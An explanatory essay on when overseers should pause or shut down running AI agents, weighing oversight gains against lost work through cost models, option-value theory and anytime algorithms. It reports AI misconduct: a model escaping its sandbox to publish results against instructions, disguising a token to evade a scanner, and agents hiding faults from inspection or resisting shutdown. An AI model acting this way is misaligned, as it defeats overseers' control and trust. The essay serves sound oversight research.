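# When to pause a running AI system: keeping the benefit of oversight without losing the system's value

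## What it means to pause a running AI system

Pausing a running AI system means halting it mid-task while keeping its state, so that it can resume later. This matters because some AI systems now work alone for hours or days, writing and running code, searching the web and sending messages, with only occasional checks by a person. Being able to halt such a system makes it possible to limit the harm it does, but halting it too readily loses the work it was there to do.

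Suppose a research group has set an AI system to work on a hard optimisation problem. After three days the system has found a better method than the group had, and its results are still improving. Then a log entry shows that it tried to reach a server nobody told it to use. It may have been fetching a data file or looking for a way around a restriction. The person on duty has to decide whether to halt it now or let it take a few more actions and see.

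OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a real case of this sort. The company gave an internal model the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a new schedule for lowering the learning rate (how much each training step changes the model) that significantly improved the results. OpenAI had told it to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the benchmark's instructions, which call for a submission on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to keep it off the outside network, and then published the method. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it.

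Halting the system during that hour would have kept the discovery and prevented the breach. Halting it before the discovery, on a vaguer suspicion, would have prevented the discovery as well, and halting it after the upload could not have taken the method back. The person watching has to decide whether to halt it without knowing which of these moments it is.

### The system and its overseer

A language model on its own only produces text. The program around it is called the harness. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes how the harness sends the model a request, performs any actions the answer calls for, reports the results back to the model, and repeats this cycle until the task is finished. The harness is ordinary software, and it holds the accounts and permissions that the actions use. An agent is the model and harness together, an AI system that pursues a task through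 many steps and acts through tools as well as text. For example, *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) cites Anthropic's documentation, in which Claude Code, the company's coding product, is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. Usage varies, and *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that some writers use "scaffold" for what developers assemble before the model starts and "harness" only for the software that then runs it.

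A halt does not need the model's agreement, because the model is separate from its harness. A model asked to send an email only produces a request, as the law professor Perez (2026) explains in *The Law of Stop*, and the program that holds the email account sends the message. Someone can revoke a password, close an account or cut a connection, and conventional software will enforce the change regardless of what text the model produces. This works only as long as the agent cannot reach those controls, and the hole in OpenAI's sandbox shows that it sometimes can. There are also usually several such programs and outside services involved, so halting one may leave the others running.

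A run is one continuous stretch of work by an AI system on a task, from when it starts until it halts or finishes. The overseer is the person, team or automatic monitor with the power to halt it. Often a person and a monitor share this role. In the arrangement OpenAI built after the episode above, for example, a monitor examines the session as a whole and can pause it, and the user then reviews what happened and may let the work continue.

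### Pauses, shutdowns and milder steps

A pause keeps the system's state so that the run can continue later, whereas a shutdown ends the run for good. The term "halt" covers both. In practice, the state includes the conversation so far, the files and the list of open tasks. In Joshi's design, the harness also writes a log from which it can rebuild the rest of the state.

Neither kind of halt necessarily stops actions the system has already started. When Joshi interrupted a thirty-second command in his own harness, the harness immediately reported that the command had aborted, but in all three trials the command ran to completion and took effect. This problem motivates the idea of a safe state, a condition in which people can leave the system and everything it has started without further harm. The problem is more severe in chemical plants, where cutting the power mid-reaction can cause the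 chemical release that operators wanted to avoid. The European Union's AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to halt in a safe state, though Perez points out that it rarely specifies what that state is.

An overseer also has options short of a halt. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, sets out a vocabulary for them, meant for companies whose agents change business records. Four steps matter most here:

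- **Slowing the run.** The overseer caps the number of actions per hour, or has the harness hold an action until some condition is met, such as the end of a security check. The system keeps working at a pace that people can follow.
- **Removing a permission.** The agent continues with fewer powers, for example without network access.
- **Requiring approval for each action.** The harness holds every proposed action until a person accepts or rejects it. This costs the most human attention.
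- **Rolling back.** The overseer restores an earlier saved state and runs a compensating action for each change the agent has made since then.

Rolling back requires the most from the surrounding software, and it cannot undo some actions, such as sending an email. Tallam therefore wants companies to sort actions beforehand by whether they can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and to require explicit permission for the last group. The scheme is sensible, but so far Tallam has tested only the part that makes the decisions, not a whole system with a live agent.

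For the research group with the odd server request, removing network access looks better than either extreme, because it closes the worrying route while the optimisation continues. The group may also learn from how the agent responds. OpenAI's earlier models mostly gave up when they met a barrier of this kind, while the new one often kept trying. If the agent starts looking for another way out, the group has a much better reason to halt it.

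In AI policy, "pause" can also mean a decision to slow the development of AI. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", and in September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed embedded evaluators and coordinated checkpoints on what new systems can do. Perez, who recounts both, rightly distinguishes them from halting a system already in operation. A government could slow the training of new models while thousands of existing agents kept working, and a company can pause one run without taking a view on what anyone should train next year. Withdrawing a model from its users falls between the two, since it stops many runs at once. OpenAI uses "pause" both for a monitor pausing a session and for its own decision to pause access to the whole model, so readers have to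 check which is meant.

### Late stops and false stops

Stopping a machine too late or without good reason can hurt people, as escalators show. According to Perez, a man named Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked red stop button. He died ten days after a transit employee finally stopped the escalator. But pressing the button needlessly is also dangerous, because the sudden stop can injure people riding. Making the button easier to find helps in an emergency but also makes needless stops more likely. Washington's transit authority at first left its buttons unadvertised because it feared pranksters, and ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

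With AI systems, the first error is a late stop, which comes after harm that an earlier stop would have prevented. The second is a false stop, which halts a system that was doing acceptable work. Whether a stop is false depends on what the system was actually doing, so an overseer can act sensibly on the evidence and still make a false stop. If the research group's agent was fetching a data file, halting it was a false stop, however suspicious the log looked.

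Two more terms help explain how an overseer makes these errors. A stopping rule determines whether to halt now, based on what the overseer has observed so far. An example is "pause after the second attempt to reach an unapproved address". The detection delay is the time, or the number of actions, between the start of bad behaviour and the alarm. A more sensitive rule usually shortens the delay but produces more false stops. OpenAI calls the first version of its new safeguards deliberately conservative and has since been tuning them to interrupt less often. It says this has not weakened them, but the claim is hard to judge because OpenAI publishes no rate for either error.

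An AI run may not be as good as before when it restarts, because halting it can lose three things. The most obvious is unfinished work, such as half an experiment or a program that does not yet run. A pause preserves this work if the harness can restore the run's state, but a shutdown may not.

Pausing a system can also mean losing the ideas it would have had later. The model came up with OpenAI's learning-rate schedule during the run, and if someone had ended the run earlier, no log would have recorded the loss. People can easily underrate a loss that leaves no trace, particularly next to a harm that everyone can see.

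Pausing a system also limits what the overseer can learn about it. OpenAI's tests before internal release missed several failures in one of its models. The company found them by watching the model in limited use, then built new tests from them. An overseer who shuts everything down at the first odd action can't see whether it is part of a pattern. The overseer can still inspect a paused system, but it produces no new behaviour to learn from. Watching longer is worthwhile only if the overseer can still step in before the system does something that nobody can undo.

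A justified halt forfeits these things as well. Stopping OpenAI's model while it probed the sandbox would have been no error at all, and it would still have ended whatever else the run might have produced. For this reason counting the two errors is not enough to judge a stopping rule. The fuller measure is the oversight gain, which is how much better the expected outcome is because the overseer can halt the system:

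oversight gain = (expected outcome when the overseer can halt the run) − (expected outcome when nobody can)

A bad enough rule for pausing leaves the system's owner worse off than having no monitor, for example when it halts most good runs and misses most bad ones.

### Two kinds of contest

So far we have treated the system as something like a faulty machine, which doesn't behave differently because somebody is about to switch it off. Perez remarks that a train resists stopping only through its momentum. But a capable agent can work out how it would be halted and act on that understanding, and so can an outsider who wants it halted or kept running.

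A system may work against its overseer without malice or even concealment. When a scanner blocked OpenAI's model from using a login token, the model split the token into two disguised fragments, rejoined them at run time, and told the user it was doing so to get past the scanner. It was still trying to finish the task. Much of the evidence for or against a halt comes from the system's own output, and a system that can predict the stopping rule may be able to stop just short of triggering it. Perez considers this corruption of the evidence the most serious part of the problem for law. He also grants that the experiments on resistance to shutdown use stylised dilemmas, and that they show what models can do but not how often they do it.

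In the other kind of contest, the system works for its overseer against an outside opponent. It might guard a network against an attacker or hold a trading position against a rival. When agents under test at OpenAI broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's security staff and its own agents detected and stopped them. Halting a defender during an attack loses the defender's work and also lets the attacker keep acting while the defender is stopped.

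An attacker may also try to trigger the pause. In one documented case that Perez cites, a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner and gave it orders; the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. An attacker can also trigger a pause without impersonating anyone, if the stopping rule is predictable. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, observed that good chess players play against the habits they have learned from an opponent's record, rather than against a perfect opponent. A stopping rule that never changes can be learned in the same way, so an attacker who works out that two failed logins pause the defending agent can pause it by deliberately failing to log in twice.

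The two contests need different rules. If overseers are worried about the agent, halts should be easy to trigger and based on evidence the agent cannot tamper with. If they are worried about an outsider, halts should be hard for the outsider to provoke and quick to reverse. Many overseers will have both worries about the same system, and no single threshold for halting it will suit both.

### The off switch in earlier writing

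Alan Turing mentioned the off switch in a BBC radio broadcast in 1951. Even if people could keep thinking machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he said, they should feel greatly humbled as a species. This assumes that someone will recognise the strategic moments, an assumption Norbert Wiener questioned in a 1960 article. A machine can act on its incoming data faster than people can follow, Wiener wrote, so "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Formal work on whether an agent will let people turn it off dates largely from 2015, when Nate Soares and colleagues set out the problem of corrigibility, which is how to design an agent that does not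 resist correction or shutdown. A year later Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed that a system which learns from rewards can learn from repeated interruptions either to avoid them or to seek them, and that designers can make only some learning algorithms safely interruptible. An interruptible system, in this sense, is one that an overseer can halt without the system learning or choosing to prevent or provoke the halt. Later work, from the off-switch game of 2017 to the theorems that Elliott Thornley published in 2025, has studied what goals and beliefs an agent must have if it is not to interfere with its off switch.

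## The cost of waiting against the cost of stopping

Whether to halt a run depends on how likely the system is to be misbehaving, how much it produces when it isn't, and how much damage it can do when it is. A model with invented numbers shows how these factors combine. In the case of the research group whose agent tried to reach an unexpected server, suppose a sound system produces work worth 10 units an hour. An unsound one produces nothing of value, and each hour it has a 2% chance of causing a loss of 5,000 units, which also ends the run. Their output looks the same until somebody inspects it, so the overseer can't detect an unsound system just by waiting for the output to stop. Let p be the probability, given the evidence so far, that the system is unsound.

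### Looking one hour ahead

Letting the system run for another hour brings an expected gain of 10(1 − p). The expected loss is p × 2% × 5,000, or 100p. Continuing is therefore better than shutting down when

10(1 − p) > 100p

which means when p is below 1/11, or about 9%.

Many automated rules for handing work back to people compare costs in this way. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives one for a language model that can either act on its own answer or pass the case to a person. The model should act only if its chance of being right is at least 1 − (cost of asking)/(cost of an error). If an error costs four times as much as asking, for example, the threshold is 75%.

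### Adding a pause

The one-hour rule compares only letting the system run and shutting it down. Suppose the run has a fixed deadline 20 hours away and p is 5%. The overseer could also pause the system for an hour to inspect it, then shut it down if the inspection finds a fault and otherwise let it run for the remaining 19 hours.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Run on to the deadline | 95% × 200 − 5% × 1,662 | about 107 |
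| Shut down now | no further work, no further risk | 0 |
| Pause for a perfect inspection | 95% × 190 | about 180 |
| Pause for an inspection that catches 60% of unsound systems | 95% × 190 − 2% × 1,594 | about 149 |

Over 20 hours, an unsound system has about a 33% chance of causing a loss of 5,000, so the average loss is 1,662. Over 19 hours, the average is 1,594. The 2% in the last row is the chance that the system is unsound and the inspection misses it.

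At 5%, the one-hour rule allows the run to continue. Continuing is better than shutting down, but pausing is better than either. Pausing loses an hour of work, worth 9.5 units on average, while a perfect inspection removes an expected loss of 83 units. Pausing is still better than continuing as long as the inspection catches at least about 8% of unsound systems. Compared with a run that nobody can halt, the oversight gain is about 74 units with the perfect inspection and 42 with the one that catches 60%.

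At this point, 19 of every 20 pauses would be false stops, meaning that the system would turn out to be sound. Pausing is still the right policy, because halting a sound system loses 10 units if the halt is a one-hour pause and 200 if it is a shutdown. The main reason to pause before shutting down is that a false stop then does little enough harm for the overseer to act on weak evidence. With the 60% inspection, pausing is the best of the three choices when p is between about 1% and 23%. Above 23%, the inspection would miss so many unsound systems that shutting down is better.

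An inspection can be worth a lot even though it doesn't change the overseer's estimate on average, because the overseer will act differently on different results. If no result could change the decision, the inspection would be worth nothing. Before a perfect inspection p is 5%; afterwards it is either 0 or 100%, and the average over the possible results is still 5%. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) proves the general version of this result for an AI system that estimates its own chance of success as it writes, and warns against concluding that waiting is worthless. It compares the estimate to a share price, whose expected change may be zero although an option to buy the share is still worth money.

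### When the assumptions fail

The table covers only inspections that never flag a sound system as unsound. Suppose the inspection sometimes does, and the overseer shuts those systems down. With the inspection that catches 60% of unsound systems, pausing is still better than letting the system run, as long as fewer than about 23% of sound systems are wrongly flagged.

The pause also has to be short and the restart clean, because any work or momentum the system loses reduces the value of pausing. With the weaker inspection, losing about four hours' work would cancel the benefit, while a perfect inspection would justify losing up to nearly nine hours.

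Few inspections are perfect after one hour, so the overseer also has to decide when to stop looking. Firms face a similar problem when they decide how long to postpone an investment they can't undo. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) argues that a firm should go ahead only when the cost of deferring the project exceeds the expected value of the information it would gain by waiting. Suppose a second hour of inspection raises the share of unsound systems caught from 60% to 80%, and a third hour raises it to 85%. The second hour raises the value of the pause from 149 to about 156, but the third would reduce it to about 151, so the overseer should decide after two hours.

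People also get worse at inspecting when they do too much of it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a monitor that scores the risk of each action an AI system proposes and sends those above a threshold to a person, who becomes less reliable as the number of cases grows. Lowering the threshold therefore makes each review less reliable. In the pause model, a team that halted every run as soon as p reached 1% might tire its inspectors so much that pausing became less useful.

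The system may also anticipate the inspection and hide its faults, which could cut the share caught from 60% to below 8%. At that point, pausing is worth less than letting the system run, even though the system is as dangerous as before.

The least obvious assumption is that the overseer can inspect the system only while it is paused. If an hour of watching the live system revealed as much as an hour of inspecting a paused one, watching would be better at p = 5%. The system would produce 9.5 units of work in that hour against an expected loss of 5 units, for a total of about 185 with perfect information. Pausing would be better for p above 9%. The overseer can therefore use the one-hour rule to decide whether to investigate with the system running or paused when both methods are equally informative. Pausing at 5% makes sense only if the live system is harder to inspect, for instance because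 it keeps changing its files or could tamper with the logs.

### Option value

Economists developed a general theory of such decisions in the 1970s, with land use in mind. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered irreversible development whose costs and benefits are still uncertain. Economists also credit the idea to Claude Henry, for *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974).

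The simplest version has two periods, as Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets it out. An owner can develop a tract of land now or preserve it for the time being. By the second period the owner will know how much the land is worth in each condition. Developing now settles the matter for both periods, whereas preserving leaves the choice open. Writing E for an expected value, the advantage of choosing after learning is

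option value = E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

In the first term, the owner learns the facts and then picks the better use. In the second, the owner commits to the use that looks better on average. The first term is never smaller, because an owner who learns the facts can still make the choice they would have made without them.

For the paused AI system, "develop" becomes "resume" and "preserve" becomes "shut down". With a perfect inspection, the first term is 180.5. The second is 100.8, the value the overseer would get by pausing for an hour, learning nothing and resuming anyway. The option value is the difference, about 80 units.

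*Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, develops a similar idea for business investment. A firm can build a factory now, at a cost it can't recover if it changes its mind, or wait to see whether the price of its product rises or falls. Building now gives up the chance to avoid a bad investment, so the expected returns have to exceed the cost by enough to make up for that, whereas the textbook test requires only that they exceed the cost.

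Fisher argues that the two theories are formally equivalent. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, distinguishes them, and the distinction can matter in the pause model. For an overseer who has already decided to pause, learning is worth about 80 units. But the ability to pause is worth only about 74, because pausing gives up 6 units of expected progress. Quoting the larger figure as the benefit of pausing therefore overstates it.

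Both theories depend on learning as well as uncertainty. The OECD defines quasi-option value, Arrow and Fisher's own term, as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Fisher points out that postponing a decision is valuable only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime, and that learning is valuable only if the decision is still open. A team that pauses its agent overnight and inspects nothing loses a night of the agent's work without gaining any information.

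*Metis AI* (2026) applies this work to AI systems. It argues that irreversible actions, such as a $500 million trade executed by a single keystroke, demand a substantially higher threshold than reversible ones because ordinary expected-value calculations treat the decision as a single event. But Fisher and Hanemann (1985) explain in *Quasi-Option Value* that option value is not a separate benefit to add to a calculation that already allows for later decisions. The table above allows for them, so an overseer who added a bonus for caution to the 180 for pausing would count option value twice. Fisher and Hanemann also repeat Arrow and Fisher's warning that an irreversible action may still be the right one.

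### When a pause keeps both options open

In the land example, only development is permanent. With an AI run, continuing may do lasting harm, but shutting down may also lose work and ideas for good.

*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) studies a similar choice about when to cut pollution. Society can't recover what it spends on the cut, which is a reason to wait for better information, but pollution may do permanent damage in the meantime. Which consideration is stronger depends on the case. In the paper's first model, for example, greater uncertainty about the future cost of pollution raises the level of damage at which a permanent cut becomes worthwhile. So uncertainty about an AI system doesn't by itself justify either shutting it down or leaving it running. It is a reason to avoid irreversible steps, and a good pause avoids them whether they would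 come from stopping the system or from letting it continue.

Not every pause does. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which is about when companies should adopt AI, repeats three conditions that Adner and Levinthal set in 2004 for calling a sequence of decisions an option. There must be a credible right to act later, a limit to what can go wrong, and a meaningful decision still to make. Each condition can fail when an overseer pauses an agent:

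- The right to resume isn't credible if the harness can't restore the run's state, or if the deadline will pass during the inspection. The pause is then a shutdown under another name.
- The possible harm has no limit if actions the system has started keep going, as the command in Joshi's harness did, or if an attacker keeps working while a defending agent is halted.
- There is no meaningful decision to make if the team always resumes after a pause because people are waiting for the results, or never resumes because nobody wants to sign for it.

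A pause can also fail because people can learn little from a halted system. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information that people can gather without going ahead from information that comes only from going ahead. Biologists can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without felling the forest. But an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil in commercial quantities off the Californian coast. If going ahead is the only way to learn, the case for going ahead, at least a little, is stronger.

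An overseer can learn some things about an AI run while it is paused, and others only by letting it continue. The paused system's logs, files and saved conversation may show why it contacted the server, but the overseer must let it run further to see whether it will try again after a refusal. In Shaikh's model all the evidence is of this second kind, because evidence of how well a small AI model is doing comes only as it writes more of its answer. The simplest rule compares handing the question to a stronger model now with letting the small model finish alone. The best rule also counts the evidence that the next few words will bring, so it hands over less readily. But in Shaikh's setting those extra words use only computing time, whereas for an agent with network access, the action that provides the evidence may itself be the harm.

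A trial run under tighter limits is often a workable alternative to keeping a system paused or resuming it in full. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* recommends much the same to companies, because a small pilot gives them specific knowledge that waiting does not, at a fraction of the cost of full adoption. The research group could run a similar pilot by reading the logs during a pause and then resuming the agent without network access. How much the group learns depends on how much freedom the agent needs before it would misbehave. Fisher and Hanemann raise the same question when they ask how much development it takes to learn anything. If the agent is dangerous only when it has network access, a run without it will be falsely reassuring.

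### Guessed probabilities and very large losses

The obvious problem with the model is that no overseer knows p, and records of past accidents don't supply it. For example, Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents from a public database of AI harms. Nobody stopped the system in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept. That figure describes what happens once things have gone wrong, but the database doesn't count the runs that went well, so it can't show what share of runs go wrong.

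Asking the AI system for the number doesn't help much either. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight language models predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a hotel guest cancelled a booking, and then choose whether to act on the prediction or pass it to a person. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of 304 combinations of model and test condition. Their willingness to act also varied widely. GPT-5-mini tended to act once its accuracy passed about 53%, whereas GPT-5-nano, from the same family, held back until about 91%. The researchers then trained a small model to compare the expected costs explicitly. It chose correctly in essentially every case when its prompt included an accuracy figure, and about 84% of the time when it had to make up its own. Estimating accuracy is harder than comparing the costs, and an estimate that is consistently too high or too low raises the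 expected cost.

Pausing depends less on accurate estimates than the alternatives do, though. With the 60% inspection, a colleague who puts p at 2% and one who puts it at 20% should both pause. The estimate of the loss can also be far off, since at p = 5% pausing remains the best choice for any loss between roughly 900 and 28,000 units. Overseers need to agree only on a range, and most of the argument for a pause that gives up little value still holds when they disagree within it.

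The formula stops being useful when the possible loss is enormous. If the loss rises from 5,000 units to 5 million, the one-hour rule halts the system whenever p, the probability that the system is unsound, exceeds about 0.01%. At p = 5%, an inspection would have to catch about 99.8% of unsound systems before pausing and resuming beat shutting down. No one can show that a complex agent has less than a one in ten thousand chance of being unsound, so in practice the formula rules out running any system for which somebody can describe a big enough disaster. Somebody can reverse the result just as easily by imagining a remote chance of an equally enormous discovery, and the answer then depends on two invented numbers.

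*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a milder version of this result, in which high enough expected harm leads to constant supervision rather than to no system at all. It chooses what share of an agent's actions to review by comparing the cost of a review with the expected harm from an unreviewed action. If the expected harm is a third of the cost of a review, people should review about a fifth of the actions. If it exceeds that cost, they should review all of them. This conclusion depends on the model's assumption that reviewed actions cause no harm. If reviewers miss one harmful action in a hundred, a large enough loss makes running the system look reckless even when people review every action.

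The best practical response is to limit the possible loss before the run starts by restricting what the agent can access, spend or delete. If such limits cut the loss in the original example from 5,000 units to 500, continuing at p = 5% is worth about 182 units, slightly more than pausing for a perfect inspection. The overseer no longer has to worry about every odd log entry, and the limits would be worth having even if they slowed the agent by a fifth.

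This reply depends on the limits holding. If the uncapped loss is 5 million and the limits have a one in a thousand chance of failing when they matter, the expected loss from an accident is about 5,500 units, more than in the original example. OpenAI's model found a way out of its sandbox in an hour, so one in a thousand is not a pessimistic guess for a capable agent. Where nobody can limit the loss with confidence, the formula's conclusion that the system shouldn't run may be correct. That decision should be made before the run, when it is least disruptive, and not left to the person on duty who has just seen a strange log entry.

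A second reply is to judge a stopping rule by how it performs over many runs, so that nobody has to guess p in each one. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) does this for coding agents, using recorded runs to work out what would have happened under different rules. For one model, stopping as soon as the agent's own tests first passed saved 24–31% of the cost but solved up to 3.9 percentage points fewer tasks. Waiting for the tests to pass twice did better. For three models in the same harness, this rule achieved 68–77% of the saving that perfect hindsight could have achieved by stopping at passing tests without losing quality. The comparison included tasks and code repositories that were not used to design the rule.

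That precaution matters because rules tuned on familiar work often do worse elsewhere. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) tested a rule that hands a task back to the user after the controlling program makes the same choice several times in a row. With the limit at three, the gain on the paper's scale fell from 0.0358 on the development tasks to 0.0225 on unfamiliar ones. With the limit at five, a gain of 0.0119 became a loss of 0.0072.

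Rare disasters are also hard to detect in such comparisons. In the original example, with 5% of systems unsound, only about 1.7% of 20-hour runs would end in the loss. A company could record a hundred runs and have nearly a one in five chance of seeing no loss, and a loss a thousand times rarer would not appear in any set of records it is likely to have. Records of many runs can therefore help set the threshold for ordinary faults, but protection against the worst cases still depends on limits set beforehand. Even for ordinary faults, the published evidence is split. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) finds that some studies measure the harm agents do outside their task and others measure whether they stop in time, but none measures both.

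## What is lost when a system is stopped mid-task

In the previous section's model, a sound system produced a steady 10 units of value an hour, but real work seldom builds up so evenly. An agent searching for a better way to train a model has a usable best result at almost any moment, so stopping it can lose almost nothing. An agent moving a company's records to a new database may have nothing usable until it finishes, and stopping it before then can lose all the value of its work.

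### Anytime algorithms

Computer scientists took up this problem in the 1980s, for robots that had little time to think. Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, imagined a robot that must classify objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. The objects arrive irregularly from behind a partition, so the robot sometimes has plenty of time to analyse an image and sometimes very little. A method that produces nothing until it finishes will often fail here, however good its final answer is. Dean and Boddy proposed what they called anytime algorithms, which have three properties:

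- Suspending and resuming them costs almost nothing.
- They return some answer whenever they stop.
- The answer improves in a well-behaved way with running time.

Dean and Boddy thought the last two properties were the distinctive ones, and these determine how much is lost in a shutdown. The loss from a pause depends mostly on how easily the work can resume.

A performance profile plots answer quality against running time. Dean and Boddy described several shapes. In one, the answer is worth nothing until the work is complete, when it gains its full value, as with the database move. In another, quality rises quickly and then levels off, as when a program keeps shortening a delivery route.

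### When more computation stops paying

Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, used such profiles to decide when a program should stop. They start from the value of the answer and subtract the cost of the time spent on it:

U(q, t) = value of an answer of quality q − cost of t hours

The table applies this to two invented runs in which each hour costs 10 units.

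| Hours | Steady search: value of answer | After cost of time | Late breakthrough: value of answer | After cost of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| 2 | 65 | 45 | 45 | 25 |
| 3 | 80 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| 4 | 88 | 48 | 90 | 50 |
| 5 | 92 | 42 | 95 | 45 |

The steady search should stop after three hours, because the fourth would add 8 units and take away 10. Hansen and Zilberstein's simpler rule stops it there, since it continues a run only while the next step is expected to add more than it takes away. They prove that this rule is optimal if the expected gains never grow as the answer improves and the amount each further hour takes away never falls. The second run breaks the first condition. Its second hour adds only 5 units, so the rule stops it after one hour with 30 units, although four hours would give 50.

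Their other rule looks further ahead. It needs records of many earlier runs, which give the probability that an answer of quality q now will have quality q′ one step later. Starting from the last possible step and working backwards, it calculates

V(q, t) = the larger of U(q, t) and the expected value of V(q′, t + 1)

U(q, t) is the value of stopping now, and the second quantity is the value of continuing and choosing well afterwards. The program stops when continuing is worth no more than stopping.

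Looking ahead can make a large difference. Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein (2018), in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, tested both rules on a program that looks for the shortest route through 50 to 90 cities. On average, the one-step rule lost 34–57% of the available value, depending on the number of cities, while the look-ahead rule lost 2–4%. The gap was much smaller on a large scheduling problem, where the one-step rule scored about 91 and the look-ahead rule about 96.

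Hansen and Zilberstein studied the cost of delay, but an overseer can add the expected harm from another hour of running to that cost. If that harm is also 10 units an hour, the total is 20 units an hour, and the steady search should stop after two hours instead of three. The late breakthrough is no longer worth waiting for, because four hours would subtract 80 units from its value of 90.

Long AI runs rarely have a reliable profile. Building one can take more than a thousand solved examples of the same problem, and a research group may be attempting its problem for the first time. Svegliato and colleagues instead fit a curve to the current run's results and extend it to predict later ones. On the route problems, this worked slightly better than the stored profiles, with losses of 1–2%. But the method relies on progress following a smooth curve, so it would be unlikely to predict a jump to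 90 after results of 40, 45 and 50.

The people stopping a system may also not know how good its current answer is. Hansen and Zilberstein point out that the best route through one set of cities might have length 100 and the best route through another 250, so a route's length alone doesn't show how much it could be improved. In open-ended research, nobody knows the best possible result.

Suppose a worrying log entry leads someone to shut down both runs in the table after three hours. The steady search loses nothing, because it had reached its best stopping point. The other run loses 30 units, although its log shows two hours of slow progress and no sign that stopping would lose so much. Slow progress is therefore weak evidence that a shutdown will lose little.

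### Interrupting a language model's reasoning

Many language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when someone interrupts that reasoning. The main models were Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2, with further tests on a larger GPT-OSS model and on models from the DeepSeek-R1 and Nemotron families. All of these are open-weight models, which researchers can run on their own machines. The experiment required this access because commercial services don't let users edit a model's reasoning midway.

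The tasks ranged from school word problems to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students, and also included programming problems. The researchers first let the model finish each task to measure how long its reasoning was. They then restarted it from 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through and either ended the reasoning and demanded an answer, asked the model to hurry, or gave it new information.

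When the researchers ended the reasoning early, the models behaved almost like anytime algorithms, and their answers were generally more accurate the later they were stopped. There were a few exceptions. Magistral, for example, did slightly better on programming when stopped late than when allowed to finish. On the AIME, stopping early mattered most for problems of medium length, because the models solved the shortest ones anyway and often failed the longest ones even without interruption.

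These curves make early stops look better than they are. After an early cut on a hard problem, the models often continued reasoning inside the answer, which could grow to ten times its normal length. In programming tasks, the extra reasoning appeared as code comments. Wu and colleagues call this reasoning leakage. Some of the accuracy at the 10% mark therefore comes from computation after the cut, and closing the model's reasoning doesn't reliably end the computation. The harness can cut off the output altogether, but the overseer may then get no usable answer.

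Asking the models to hurry did little damage on easy tasks. On harder ones, accuracy fell by up to 30%, largely because of what the researchers call panic, in which a model ends its reasoning almost immediately after the request. GPT-OSS-20B panicked in about 30% of AIME attempts when the request came 30% of the way through, but in only 5% when it came 90% of the way through. The larger GPT-OSS-120B panicked more often. In one lottery problem, GPT-OSS had already counted the 115 winning draws when the request arrived. It wrote that figure down correctly again, but got the last division wrong and answered 1/105 instead of 1/115.

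New information caused the largest losses. The researchers changed details of each problem beforehand and supplied the correction partway through, for example that a jury's scores start at 1, not 0. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. A common reason was self-doubt, in which the model's reasoning treats the correction as possibly wrong and continues with the old version. Adding a sentence, written as if by the model, saying it had verified that the update came from the user solved this on the easier math problems but helped less on AIME and programming problems. The same sentence would presumably also make the model more likely to accept a false correction, which is a risk if an attacker can reach the model.

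With that sentence added, finishing the interrupted reasoning usually took less computation than starting again, so the partial reasoning kept much of its value even when the problem changed. For GPT-OSS on programming tasks, total computation never exceeded 110% of an uninterrupted attempt.

Wu and colleagues tested single answers, not long agent runs. Their models had no files to keep consistent or outside services to wait for, and no time passed during the interruption. The researchers expect the same failures in agents that use tools, but left testing this for later work. All three failures also appeared in GPT-5.4-Mini, but its built-in reasoning had been switched off and replaced with a written substitute, so the result is only weak evidence about the model's normal reasoning.

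Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) come closer to a real run in *When Users Change Their Mind*. They gave six models 165 tasks on websites such as a shop, a forum and a map. About 60% of the way through, a simulated user added, corrected or withdrew a requirement. When the user added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 55% of the tasks, compared with 13% when the user never supplied it. Most of the successes came within ten actions of the interruption.

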